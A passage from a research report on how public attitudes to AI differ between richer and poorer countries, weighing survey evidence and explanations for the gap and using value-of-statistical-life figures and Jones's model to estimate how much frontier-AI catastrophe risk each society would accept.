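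Wording matters just as much within rich countries. In Ready Research's database, agreement is 54% on questions about concern over extinction from AI and 28% on questions about perceptions of the risk. Including YouGov's figures, agreement ranges from a tenth of people to more than half. A pollster who used one wording in Germany and another in Ghana would learn almost nothing from the difference in results.

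Countries rank differently again on support for limits on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was among the countries where agreement that "AI requires regulation" was highest. But when respondents had to choose between pairs of hypothetical policies, the preference for safety over innovation was weakest in China, where it was small enough to be due to chance. Chinese respondents may want the government to manage AI without wanting it to slow AI down. The policies covered workplaces, policing and warfare, so even choosing "safety" mostly meant guarding against harms well short of a global catastrophe.

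Low awareness could raise or lower support for limits on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found more support for regulation among people who knew more about AI. In the United States, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that people who scored high on a quiz about AI were more likely to call its risks a good reason not to develop expert-level or superhuman systems. Both results suggest that support would rise as people in poorer countries learn more. However, GovAI's research review *What does the public think about AI* reports that people who understand AI better are often both more optimistic overall and more concerned about certain risks.

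Agreement bias can also inflate support for limits. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for a ban with three statements, including one in favour of "banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". Agreeing with any of the three counts as support for a ban, so someone who strongly agrees with everything scores 7, the maximum. The paper's scale for slowing AI down includes one reversed statement, so the same person scores 5, still above the midpoint of 4.

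### Whether everyday attitudes carry over

In defense of the usual polls, excitement about chatbots may be a fair stand-in for tolerance of bigger risks. There is some evidence for this. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI in general is beneficial, ahead of hawkish views on foreign policy. If that holds for frontier AI, countries that are more hopeful about AI may well be more permissive about its risks.

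The same survey also shows where the stand-in fails. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries, so people who like AI still distinguish between its uses. And people who saw more risk in AI were *more* supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Perhaps they thought their country needed it because rivals would have it. People who worry about a technology don't always want to hold it back, and a government that fears frontier AI might try to get it first. Eight of the nine countries were rich, and the ninth was China, so it is unclear whether these patterns hold in poorer countries such as Nigeria.

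### The missing evidence

No survey described so far gives people in both richer and poorer countries a stated chance of an AI catastrophe and asks whether a stated benefit would justify it. Several simpler things are missing too:

- a question about AI catastrophe, in the same words, put to representative samples in richer and poorer countries
- any question about extinction risk, superintelligence or a pause in a low-income country since ChatGPT appeared
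- answers broken down by income within poorer countries, which would show whether the people in greatest need accept the most risk
- a question that separates who gets the benefit from who suffers the harm.

The Global Dialogues, run by a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project, have too few participants per country to fill these gaps. The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that seven rounds drew more than 6,000 people from 70 countries to discuss how they use AI and whether they trust it. But the three rounds between March and May 2025 had about 1,000 participants each, according to the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. If each round's participants were spread evenly over 70 countries, there would be about 14 per country, with a margin of error of about 26 points either way. The dialogues could compare large regions, but they take place through an AI-run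 interface, which presumably leaves out people who are offline.

### Three questions worth asking

The draft questions below specify the benefit, the odds of a bad outcome, and who would be harmed. An interviewer could read them aloud and show a sheet of 1,000 dots with the bad outcomes in red.

1. "Companies could build a new kind of AI. If it goes well, every family in this country will have a good doctor and a good teacher within ten years. If it goes badly, nobody will be able to control it, and one person in ten will die, in this country and every other. There is 1 chance in 1,000 that it goes badly. Should governments allow companies to build it?" After a yes, the interviewer raises the danger to 1 in 100 and then 1 in 10. After a no, the interviewer lowers it to 1 in 10,000 and then 1 in a million.
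2. "Now suppose there is 1 chance in 100 that it goes badly, and that this would still kill one person in ten in every country. Families in this country would get the doctors and teachers first. Should governments allow it?" A random half of respondents hear instead that families in the countries that build the AI would get them first, and that families here would wait another 20 years.
3. "Companies could build it now, with 10 chances in 1,000 that it goes badly and kills one person in ten in every country. Or governments could make them wait ten years for more safety work, which would cut the danger to 1 chance in 1,000. Your family would then get the doctor and teacher ten years later. Which would you choose?"

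The first question gives a range for the largest *p* a person would accept in the break-even sum. Because everyone hears the same odds, differences in risk perception should matter much less. Researchers could then compare families who live near a clinic with families who don't. If need makes people accept more risk, the families with no clinic nearby should say yes at higher odds. The second question tests whether people object to the danger itself or to bearing it for someone else's benefit.

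The third is closest to the choice an international agreement would involve, since most proposed limits would delay frontier AI rather than ban it permanently. Waiting lowers the chance of losing a tenth of the population by 9 in 1,000, which in a country of 50 million people would prevent 45,000 deaths on average. Someone who believes that ten extra years of good medical care would save more than 45,000 lives could sensibly choose to go ahead now.

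These questions would need testing first, because people find very small probabilities hard and often give the same answer at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Researchers could follow Gallup, which held trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom before finalising its own AI questions, partly because it expected many respondents elsewhere to have heard of AI without ever using it. Researchers should also vary the odds in the first question between respondents, to see whether the opening number sways the answer, and accept "I don't know enough to say" as a reply.

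Reliably detecting a ten-point difference between two groups takes about 400 people in each, or more if interviewers visit clusters of neighbouring homes. An ordinary national survey can include that many people. Adding Ipsos's question about excitement to the same interview would show whether people who are excited about AI products accept a higher chance of catastrophe.

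## Testing the explanations for the gap

Online survey respondents in poorer countries are much more excited about everyday AI than people in rich countries, and about equally worried. Material need could explain the difference in excitement, but poorer countries also have different jobs, different governments and younger populations, any of which could produce the same correlation between GDP and hope. Comparing people within a country makes the explanations easier to tell apart, because they predict that different groups will be hopeful.

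| Explanation | Between countries | Within a country |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent material need | The poorest countries are the most hopeful | Poor people are more hopeful than their better-off neighbours |
| Jobs less exposed to AI | Hope falls as office work becomes more common | Farmers and manual workers are more hopeful than office staff |
| Trust in government | Worry is lower where people trust their own regulators | People who trust regulators worry less |
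| Low awareness of harms | Worry rises with how much people have heard | People who have heard the most worry the most |
| A younger population | Younger countries are more hopeful | Young people are more hopeful |
| Recent fast growth | Fast-growing countries are more hopeful | Personal income makes little difference |
| A wish to change the status quo | Dissatisfied countries are more hopeful | People with little stake in how things are now are more hopeful |

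### How closely optimism follows development

The British website Economics Observatory describes a study of about 14,000 workers in 31 countries, which found that workers in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's economic impact. The website doesn't give the size of this link or the statistical model behind it. It lists three possible reasons for the link, which it calls hard to test. Workers in poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise industry and make up for missing skills, workers in richer countries may know more about the dangers of information technology, and generative AI automates the kind of service work that is more common in rich countries.

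*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.44 across 37 countries between the average pay of senior professionals and the share of people in Gillespie and colleagues' online survey who think AI's benefits exceed its risks. Pay therefore accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation between countries (0.44² ≈ 0.19). The correlation remains statistically significant after adjusting for how many people have postsecondary degrees, but senior pay is hard to separate from age, type of job and system of government.

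### Urgent need

Within countries, Ipsos has repeatedly found the opposite of what the need explanation predicts. Higher earners were the most positive about AI in its 2026 survey, which Ipsos also published in a local edition, *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026). Ipsos' earlier *AI is making the world more nervous* shows the same pattern, and also greater enthusiasm in emerging markets.

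*My Boss the Computer* (2021) found the same pattern in a smaller sample, a survey of 1,015 international students from 48 countries about AI that reads workers' emotions and helps to manage them. Students with higher incomes viewed it more positively, yet students from less developed regions, such as Africa and Central Asia, were less concerned about AI managers. Students who go abroad are an unusual group, but their answers show how the ecological fallacy could mislead someone using real data on AI.

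A reasonable reply is that money buys phones, data and schooling, so a poor person may need a chatbot badly and still never have seen one do anything useful. A fairer test would compare richer and poorer people who have equally good access. Anthropic's interviews partly do this, because everyone interviewed already used Claude. Interviewees in Central and South Asia were more likely than others to want AI mainly for learning (14% and 13%, against 8% worldwide), and people in low- and middle-income countries mentioned teacher shortages and the cost of tutors. Hopes of starting a business were most common in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, and South and Central Asia, while North Americans more often wanted help managing their lives. Need therefore seems to shape what people hope for, much as Arora says. But Anthropic doesn't report feelings by personal income, so the interviews can't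 show whether the neediest users are the most hopeful.

People who lack access to a professional don't always welcome an AI substitute, either. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* describes a 20-country study of fears about AI in six occupations. According to The Brighter Side of News' *What do people think about AI replacing human jobs?*, fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, especially of AI doctors and judges, and lowest in Japan, Turkey and China. India has far fewer doctors per person than the United States. If the lack of an alternative were the deciding factor, Indians should have been among the least afraid of an AI doctor.

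### Jobs that AI can do

*The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, a World Bank paper by Demombynes, Langbein and Weber (2025), estimates how much AI overlaps with people's work. It takes an index that matches the abilities each occupation needs with what AI applications can do, and applies it to labour force surveys covering 25 countries and about 3 million workers. On the paper's scale, dancers score 0, bus drivers about 50 and financial managers 100.

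| Income class | Average exposure of workers |
|---|---|
| United States (high income) | 62 |
| Upper-middle income | 49 |
| Lower-middle income | 44 |
| Low income | 37 |

The true differences are probably larger, because the index assumes that a bookkeeper in Malawi does the same tasks as one in Ohio, which exaggerates exposure in poorer countries. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) adjusts for the tasks workers do in each of 108 countries and puts the exposure of workers in low-income countries about 0.8 standard deviations below that of workers in high-income ones. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, in this case among American workers. Most of the difference comes from people doing different tasks in the same occupation.

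Lower exposure would make it reasonable to worry less about losing a job. In Anthropic's interviews, worry about jobs and the economy predicted overall feelings about AI better than any other concern. About 25% of interviewees in North America raised this worry, compared with 18% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Across the 12 regions, the correlation between the share who raised it and the share with negative feelings is about 0.73.

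However, the difference in job worries is too small to explain the whole gap in negative feelings. Negative feelings were 10.3 points less common in Sub-Saharan Africa than in North America, while worry about jobs was only 6.4 points less common. Even if all the extra worried North Americans felt negative only because of jobs, that would explain about six of the ten points. Part of the 6.4-point difference also exists because interviewees in Sub-Saharan Africa raised fewer concerns of any kind. Among interviewees who raised at least one concern, the difference in job worries falls to about 4.5 points.

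Exposure explains attitudes less well within countries. Urban and better-educated workers tend to be the most enthusiastic about AI, although Demombynes and colleagues find that they are also the most exposed, which should make them the most pessimistic. In the United States, the Boston Fed's *Shaping the Future of Work* found that only 5% of people with doctorates expected AI to worsen their finances within a year, half the share among all respondents. A second World Bank publication, *From predictions to practice*, compares the exposure estimates with data on actual AI use and finds that they largely match. In middle-income countries, AI use is concentrated among teachers and information technology workers, who are also the sort of people who join online panels. The respondents behind the high levels of excitement that Ipsos reports for Indonesia and India therefore have unusually exposed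 jobs for their countries.

Exposure to AI isn't necessarily a threat. The index counts a task as exposed whether AI would take it over or help someone do it faster, and an educated worker may expect help. But if people expect exposure to help them, low exposure is no reason for a country to be hopeful.

Surveys also disagree about whether workers in countries that are hopeful about AI worry less about their jobs. The payroll company ADP found that workers were more afraid of being replaced in the markets where they were most optimistic about AI, according to HR Leader. Egypt had the highest share who strongly agreed that AI would help their jobs, at 36%. Agreement bias could explain some of this pattern. In *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in four democracies, the Danes were the least afraid of AI taking their own jobs, while 27% of Indians named automation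 as the greatest threat to their careers over the next ten years. Denmark has plenty of office work and a generous safety net. The Danes' low fear fits *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), a nine-country survey in which workers viewed automation more positively where safety nets were strong.

Any explanation based on chatbots taking over office work also has a timing problem. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) surveyed eight countries well before ChatGPT, and people in the countries with lower HDI ranks were already more optimistic about AI's effects on society.

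### Trust in government

Poushter and colleagues also report the share of people who trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, which runs from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. Indians are among the least worried about AI and Greeks among the most. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between this trust and the share of people mainly concerned about AI is about −0.51, stronger than the 0.34 for GDP per person. The correlation with trust is still about −0.42 without India.

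Trust in a country's own regulation of AI is a good explanation for differences between individual countries, but it explains little of the gap between richer and poorer ones. When each country is weighted equally, 54% of people in the 16 high-income countries trust their own country to regulate AI, compared with 56% in the nine poorer ones. Without India, the figure for the poorer group drops to 52%. Differences between individual countries are much larger, with trust about twice as high in Germany (70%) and the Netherlands (68%) as in Brazil (36%) and Argentina (33%).

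Within countries, people who are excited about AI tend to have more trust in their country to regulate it. In Greece, 51% of those who are mainly excited about AI have this trust, compared with 16% of those who are mainly concerned, and Pew found the same pattern in 18 other countries. It is hard to say which comes first, since trust in the regulator may ease people's concerns, or people who like AI may assume that it is easy to regulate. Supporters of the governing party are also more trusting in most countries, so some respondents are probably expressing approval of the government more than a view about AI.

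Nigeria does not fit the explanation that people worry less about AI when they trust their own country to regulate it. Only 46% of Nigerians have that trust, yet few are mainly concerned about AI. A much larger share, 79%, trust the United States to regulate it, and the same share trust China.

The type of government may also matter. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared 47 countries and found that people in more democratic ones accept and trust AI less. People may hear more criticism of AI where the press is free, or feel freer to criticise it themselves. But democracies are richer on average, so this finding partly repeats the income pattern, and the data appear to come from the same online survey by Gillespie and colleagues. In Pew's representative samples, the two least worried countries, South Korea and India, are both democracies.

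### Awareness and age

People in poorer countries may be hopeful because they haven't yet heard about the harms. Comparisons between countries give this explanation a little support. In Pew's data, the share of people who have heard a lot about AI has a correlation of about 0.36 with the share who are mainly concerned, almost the same as the correlation between GDP and concern.

Within countries, by contrast, people who have heard more about AI are often more excited about it. Among South Koreans who have heard a lot about AI, 39% are mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who have heard a little. Limited knowledge doesn't reliably make people in rich countries optimistic either. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and found limited knowledge of AI together with widespread pessimism about its effect on jobs. However, surveys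 seldom measure whether people have heard about AI's dangers, as opposed to AI in general. Awareness might therefore still matter for frontier risk, where the argument for worrying needs some explanation.

Age looks like a more promising explanation at first. Pew found an age gap in 19 countries, where people aged 50 and over were on average about 19 points more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned. Suppose the share of adults over 50 is 30 points lower in a poorer country than in a richer one, and the share under 35 is 30 points higher. Age alone would then make the poorer country's share of concerned people about 6 points lower (0.30 × 19), which is more than the gap of less than five points between Pew's richer and poorer countries.

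But Pew found no clear age gap in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria or Turkey, which are five of its nine poorer countries and include all three lower-middle-income ones. If young and old Kenyans feel much the same about AI, the country's young population can't explain its overall attitude.

Ipsos's 2026 figures suggest that young people mostly have stronger feelings about AI. Averaged across 32 countries, people under 35 were the most likely to be both excited (56%) and nervous (52%). Young people are also more hopeful about AI at work. Fortune (2026) reports that in another ADP survey, 20% of workers aged 18 to 26 strongly agreed that AI would help their jobs in the next year, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. A younger population probably explains some of the extra excitement in Ipsos's poorer countries, but it is a poor explanation for their low worry, because young people were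 also more nervous.

### Growth and the status quo

The economics newsletter Noahpinion, in *Why Americans fear the AI future*, attributes American pessimism about AI to five decades of slow growth and rising inequality. On this view, people judge a new technology by whether recent change has benefited them. Ipsos similarly says in *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* that excitement about AI seems tied to economic outlooks.

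South Korea, China and India all fit the growth explanation, as their economies have grown enormously within living memory. So do Italy, Brazil and Greece, which were among the five most worried countries in Pew's survey and where incomes have barely grown in a decade or more. The other two were the United States and Australia, where incomes have grown considerably more. Japan has had some of the slowest growth of any rich country since 1990, yet only 28% of Japanese were mainly concerned, compared with 37% of people in Poland, which has had some of the fastest growth in Europe. Growth may be part of the answer, but it doesn't explain American concern well.

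Ipsos similarly suggests in its 2026 report that people in some countries want to protect the status quo while people in others want to change it. This has some intuitive appeal, since someone with a secure job and a pension has more to lose from upheaval than a trader in Kampala who can't get a loan. A Ugandan entrepreneur told Anthropic's interviewer that funding is very hard to get from Africa, and that building technology that works is probably the only way into the market.

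The idea that people are hopeful about AI because they want change could be circular, since any country hopeful about AI can look like one that wants change. Testing it would require a separate measure of the desire for change, such as a survey question about whether society needs radical reform. Like the need explanation, it also doesn't easily explain why higher earners, who presumably have the most to protect, are the most positive about AI.

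Much of the gap may come from a few rich countries that are unusually worried about AI. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that the United States, Canada, Australia and Great Britain are all more nervous and less excited about AI than other countries. The same four stand out in Pew's survey, where an average of 45.8% of their people are mainly concerned, compared with 33.3% in the other 12 high-income countries and 31.6% in the nine poorer ones. Without these four English-speaking countries, the gap in worry shrinks from almost five percentage points to about two, even before any correction for people who gave no answer. Germany and Japan are also rich but don't share the four countries' higher level of concern.

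### An earlier argument about affluence

Social scientists have had a similar dispute about the environment. For much of the 1970s and 1980s, many assumed that only people in rich countries were well off enough to care about it, a view later known as the affluence hypothesis. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart supplied the best-known theory behind it, arguing that people who grow up with economic security come to put more weight on quality of life and self-expression, which he called postmaterialist values.

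In 1992, Gallup's affiliates tested the assumption that environmental concern rises with wealth by interviewing people in 24 countries, from Norway and Switzerland to India, Nigeria and the Philippines, for the Health of the Planet survey. The sociologist Riley Dunlap and his colleagues found that people in the poorer countries were at least as concerned about the environment as people in the rich ones. In 1995, Dunlap and Angela Mertig compared the survey's measures of concern with national income and found that concern was more often lower in richer countries than higher.

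Inglehart replied the same year with data from 43 societies in the World Values Survey. He argued that environmental concern had two sources, which he called "objective problems" and "subjective values". In his view, people in poorer countries cared because their air and water were polluted, while the Dutch and the Scandinavians cared because of their values. Dunlap's side answered that people in poorer countries also worried about distant problems such as rainforest loss, which local pollution couldn't explain.

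Some of the disagreement arose because surveys asked different questions. Andreas Diekmann and Axel Franzen showed in 1999 that people in poorer countries rated environmental problems as very serious, but that people in richer countries gave them higher priority and were more willing to pay to fix them. In this report's terms, what people would give up for safety depended partly on affluence, but their perception of risk did not.

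That is close to what the AI surveys show so far, since people in richer and poorer countries worry about AI to a similar degree but differ in how excited they are about it. The precedent is a good reason to doubt that worry is a luxury. It doesn't rule out the narrower claim that poorer people would give up less for safety, because Diekmann and Franzen did find that wealth affected what people would give up for the environment. The comparison is also weak in one respect, because a family in Delhi can smell the air, but nobody has experienced a frontier AI catastrophe. Inglehart's "objective problems" therefore can't yet make people in poorer countries worry about one.

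### Whether the hopes are realistic

A gain should count for less if it may never arrive. In the break-even calculation, a gain of 30 against a loss of 90 justified a risk of up to 25%. If only a third of that gain reaches people, the limit drops to 10%.

The development blog Under Development argues that poor countries stand to gain less from AI than rich ones, and that the mobile phone is a misleading precedent. Phone networks could spread without landlines, but AI needs electricity, devices, connections and local data all at once. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. Only about 27% of the region's people use mobile broadband, while another 60% have coverage but don't use it and about 13% have no coverage. For the poorest fifth, an entry-level internet device costs around 99% of a month's income.

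AI trained elsewhere can also fail locally. In a South African screening study, a tuberculosis model flagged only about a quarter of the abnormal X-rays. A dermatology app reportedly about 70% accurate on mostly light-skinned patients listed the right diagnosis among its top five only 17% of the time in Uganda. Even a correct diagnosis may not help if patients lack treatment. For example, finding a tumour early does little good where chemotherapy drugs are scarce.

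The blog's economic argument follows from the exposure estimates. About 57% of workers in low-income countries farm, compared with 3% in high-income ones, and AI raises productivity mostly in office work. Low exposure protects people from losing their jobs, but it also rules out an economic boom from AI.

One objection is that a technology as useful as AI will attract investment in whatever it needs, including power lines. *Under Development* replies that electricity has been useful for 140 years, but hundreds of millions of Africans still lack it. This reply seems right for the next decade.

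The objection about scarce experts is better. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) points out that rich countries worry about AI displacing doctors, lawyers and programmers, while poorer countries don't have enough of them. Helping a radiologist who serves a million people does more good than helping one who serves ten thousand. *Under Development* accepts that this matters for human welfare but distinguishes welfare from economic growth. Acceptable risk should be judged by welfare, though, and a child getting the right treatment improves welfare even if GDP stays flat.

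Others argue that poorer countries won't need many office workers once AI can work alone. The blog's reply is that the value would then go to whoever owns the systems, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. This is a strong argument about profits, but it is weaker about the benefits to users such as patients and farmers, who can use good advice from a model that a Californian company owns. The argument also gets weaker as AI agents need less skilled supervision, although agents can't replace a missing operating theatre.

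The UN's 2025 Human Development Report takes a middle position. According to Brookings, it argues that whether AI meets people's expectations is a matter of choice, and that incentives and institutions will determine how much people benefit.

Hopes that AI will help with tutoring, information and small businesses seem reasonable for people who already have a phone and can pay for data. Hopes that it will help people who are offline, or that whole economies will catch up, seem much less well founded. Online surveys mostly reach people who are already connected. A hopeful respondent in Lagos may well be right about her own prospects, but her answer may still be poor evidence of what AI will do for a village without electricity.

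### The explanations against the evidence

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent need | People in poorer regions more often want AI for learning or starting a business | Higher earners are the most positive; fear of AI doctors is high in India | Shapes what people hope for, but doesn't make poor people more hopeful |
| Less exposed jobs | Exposure rises with national income; regions with fewer job worries feel better about AI | Educated city-dwellers are the most exposed and the keenest | Explains part of the gap between regions |
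| Trust in government | Tracks worry better than GDP does, between and within countries | Richer and poorer countries trust their regulators about equally | Explains differences between countries, but not the income gap |
| Low awareness | Worry is slightly higher where more people have heard a lot | People who have heard a lot are often more excited | Weak for everyday AI, untested for frontier risk |
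| Younger population | Older people worry more in 19 of Pew's 25 countries | No clear age gap in five of the nine poorer countries | Explains some excitement, little of the low worry |
| Recent fast growth | South Korea, China and India are hopeful; Italy and Greece are worried | Japan, Poland, Australia and the United States don't fit | Plausible, but nobody has tested it properly |
| Wish to change the status quo | Hopes of starting a business are most common in poorer regions | Higher earners are the most positive; no separate measure of the wish for change | Too vague to test yet |
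| Gloom in English-speaking countries | Without four of them, Pew's gap in worry shrinks from almost five points to about two | Doesn't explain the extra excitement in online surveys | Accounts for most of the gap in worry |

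## Calculating how much risk a poorer society would accept

Without a survey that tells respondents the odds of catastrophe, the best guide to how much risk a society would accept is how much people will pay to be slightly safer. Economists have estimated this for decades, and their results allow a rough calculation that supports a modest version of the luxury argument. For the same percentage gain in living standards, a poorer society would probably accept somewhat more risk than a richer one, though the richer society can accept more if the poorer one gains much less.

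### What people pay for a little safety

Suppose 10,000 Americans would each pay $940 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $9.4 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The $9.4 million is the value of a statistical life, meaning the amount a person would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. It isn't the worth of a person, or what anyone would pay to escape certain death. Economists estimate it from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay, or by asking people in surveys what they would pay for a lower risk.

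In 2015, $940 was 1.6% of average income in the United States but most of a year's average income in Malawi, which was $1,120 even after adjusting for lower prices. People in Malawi can't pay as much for the same safety, and the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life measures how much less they pay. If one country has half the income of another, its value of a statistical life is half as large with an elasticity of 1 and about 35% as large with an elasticity of 1.5 (0.5^1.5 ≈ 0.35).

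Researchers disagree about the right elasticity. US regulators have typically assumed 0.4 to 0.6 for changes in Americans' income over time. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) says that such figures "appear nonsensical" for much poorer populations. An elasticity of 0.5 would mean that the average Malawian would give up about 12% of a year's income for the same safety improvement that an American would give up 1.6% for.

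*Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) estimates that the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life is 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere, and recommends using 1.0 to compare countries. It puts the average value of a statistical life at $107,000 in low-income countries, $420,000 in lower-middle-income countries, $1.2 million in upper-middle-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income countries. Masterman and Viscusi's second paper, *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, uses survey answers instead of wages and puts the elasticity at about 0.55 for richer countries and 1.0 for poorer ones.

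Robinson, Hammitt and O’Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, prefer 1.5 for poorer countries, and advise analysts to repeat their sums with 1.0. The choice matters a great deal, as their three recommended formulas show when applied to India and Malawi:

| | India | Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Average income, 2015 (adjusted for prices) | $6,060 | $1,120 |
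| Elasticity 1.5, starting from the US value | about $310,000 | about $25,000 |
| Elasticity 1.0, starting from the average for rich countries | about $610,000 | about $110,000 |
| Elasticity 1.0, starting from the US value | about $970,000 | about $180,000 |

Malawi's highest figure is seven times its lowest, and direct evidence can't show which is right. Robinson and colleagues found only 26 usable studies from countries that had been low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years. The studies came from 15 countries, none of which is still low-income. After dropping results that looked implausible, the researchers had 15 estimates, which implied elasticities between 1.1 and 2.6, averaging 1.5.

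The 15 estimates in that range are weak evidence that the true elasticity is above 1, because the researchers dropped any study in which people in a poorer country valued safety more highly, relative to their income, than Americans do. An elasticity below 1 produces that result, so every remaining estimate had to be above 1. The researchers also dropped very low values, which would have implied the highest elasticities. Their reasons are sensible, since a family short of food has less to spare for safety.

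### The same sum or the same percentage

Whether poverty makes people accept more risk depends on how the benefit is measured. If the benefit is a fixed sum of money, a poorer person accepts far more risk. By the figures above, $100 would compensate an average American for an added 1 in 94,000 risk of death. It would compensate an average Malawian for an added risk of about 1 in 1,800 if the elasticity is 1.0, or 1 in 250 if it is 1.5.

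By contrast, a 10% rise in one year's income would compensate the American for a risk of roughly 1 in 1,600. With an elasticity of 1.0, the figure is the same for the Malawian, because the gain and the value of safety both shrink in proportion to income. The Malawian would accept more risk than the American only if the elasticity were above 1, up to about 1 in 220 at an elasticity of 1.5.

Some benefits of AI look more like the $100. A chatbot that explains fractions may teach a child in Lilongwe about as much as it would teach a child in Lyon. Economic growth is closer to the 10%, and most economic models of AI and catastrophe are about growth.

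### Jones's model

These calculations concern risks of around 1 in 1,000. Frontier AI might bring much larger gains and dangers, and to weigh these, economists need a theory of how well-being rises with consumption. The best-known one is in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run it, then switches it off and keeps the higher consumption permanently.

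The decision depends on how much people value a year of life compared with what they consume in it. Jones values a statistical life at $10 million for an American with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. If the danger is 1% a year, running the AI for another year brings an expected loss of about 6% of a year's consumption and a gain of 10%, so it is worthwhile. But as people get richer they value life more highly, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

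How soon that happens depends on a number called γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling that even infinite wealth can't lift. With a danger of 1% a year, Jones gets these results:

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
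|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the danger is 2% a year instead, the loss from one more year is 12% and the gain is 10%, so Americans should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is. Jones acknowledges that the 1% and 2% are made up. The model helps show which assumptions matter, but someone who wanted to justify a particular policy could pick a γ that did so.

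*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion but assumes that the danger increases as the economy grows. Society should still tolerate very little risk when γ is above 1, however fast AI makes the economy grow. When γ is 1 or below, society should tolerate much more risk, and faster growth justifies extra risk.

Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk of catastrophe worth taking in a version of the model where AI can make people live longer. With γ at 2, growth of 10% a year justifies a risk of 4.9%, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. The ceiling on well-being from consumption doesn't apply to longer life, which also directly offsets the danger of dying in a catastrophe. This matters for poorer countries because people there die younger.

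Everyone in the model has the same income, so it has no rich and poor countries. But Jones remarks that people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards. He doesn't quantify this, but we can do so with his formula. If γ is 1, a year of life in a country with a fifth of American consumption is worth 4.4 years of local consumption, compared with six in the United States. At a danger of 2% a year, Americans would never switch the AI on, while the poorer country would run it for about six years and accept a total risk of about 11%.

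### A richer and a poorer country

A simpler calculation shows what drives the difference. It is illustrative, and the "countries" are just two levels of consumption. Suppose that well-being at consumption *c* is

*v*(*c*) = *u* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or *u* + ln *c* when γ = 1,

and that death counts as zero. The constant *u* sets how good life is compared with death. If AI goes well, it multiplies consumption by *G*. If it goes badly, everyone dies. The largest acceptable risk is

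*p*\* = 1 − *v*(*c*)/*v*(*Gc*).

This restates the break-even calculation from the start of the report. The gain *B* is the rise in well-being, *v*(*Gc*) − *v*(*c*), and the loss *L* is all of the person's current well-being, *v*(*c*).

Give the richer country a consumption of 1 and, following Jones, a well-being of 6. Give the poorer country a consumption of 0.2, and let AI double consumption in both. With γ = 1, *u* is 6, and the steps are:

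- In the richer country, well-being rises from 6 to 6.69, so *p*\* = 1 − 6/6.69 = 10.4%.
- In the poorer country, it rises from 4.39 to 5.08, so *p*\* = 1 − 4.39/5.08 = 13.6%.

Both countries gain the same 0.69. The poorer country accepts a bit more risk only because its people have less well-being to lose.

With γ = 2, the richer country's limit falls to 7.7% and the poorer country's rises to 55.6%. The poorer country's limit is so high because well-being there now starts at only 2 and more than doubles, to 4.5.

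Each value of γ implies an elasticity, so measured elasticities help to choose between these cases. When γ is 1, a year of life is worth 6 times the richer country's yearly consumption in the richer country and 0.88 times the same yearly consumption in the poorer one. The value is 6.8 times as high in the richer country and income is 5 times as high, so the elasticity is about 1.2 (ln 6.8/ln 5). The table adds the values of γ that match an elasticity of 1.0, as Viscusi and Masterman recommend, and 1.5, as Robinson and colleagues prefer.

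| γ | Implied elasticity | Richer country, consumption doubles | Poorer country, consumption doubles | Poorer country, consumption rises 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1.0 | 10.9% | 10.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 10.4% | 13.6% | 4.0% |
| 1.25 | 1.5 | 9.6% | 19.1% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 7.7% | 55.6% | 29.4% |

If the elasticity is exactly 1 and gains are proportional to income, the two countries accept the same risk, so the luxury argument does not hold. At 1.5, the poorer country accepts about twice as much risk. The 55.6% figure requires an elasticity of 2.7, which is higher than any of the 15 estimates that remained after screening.

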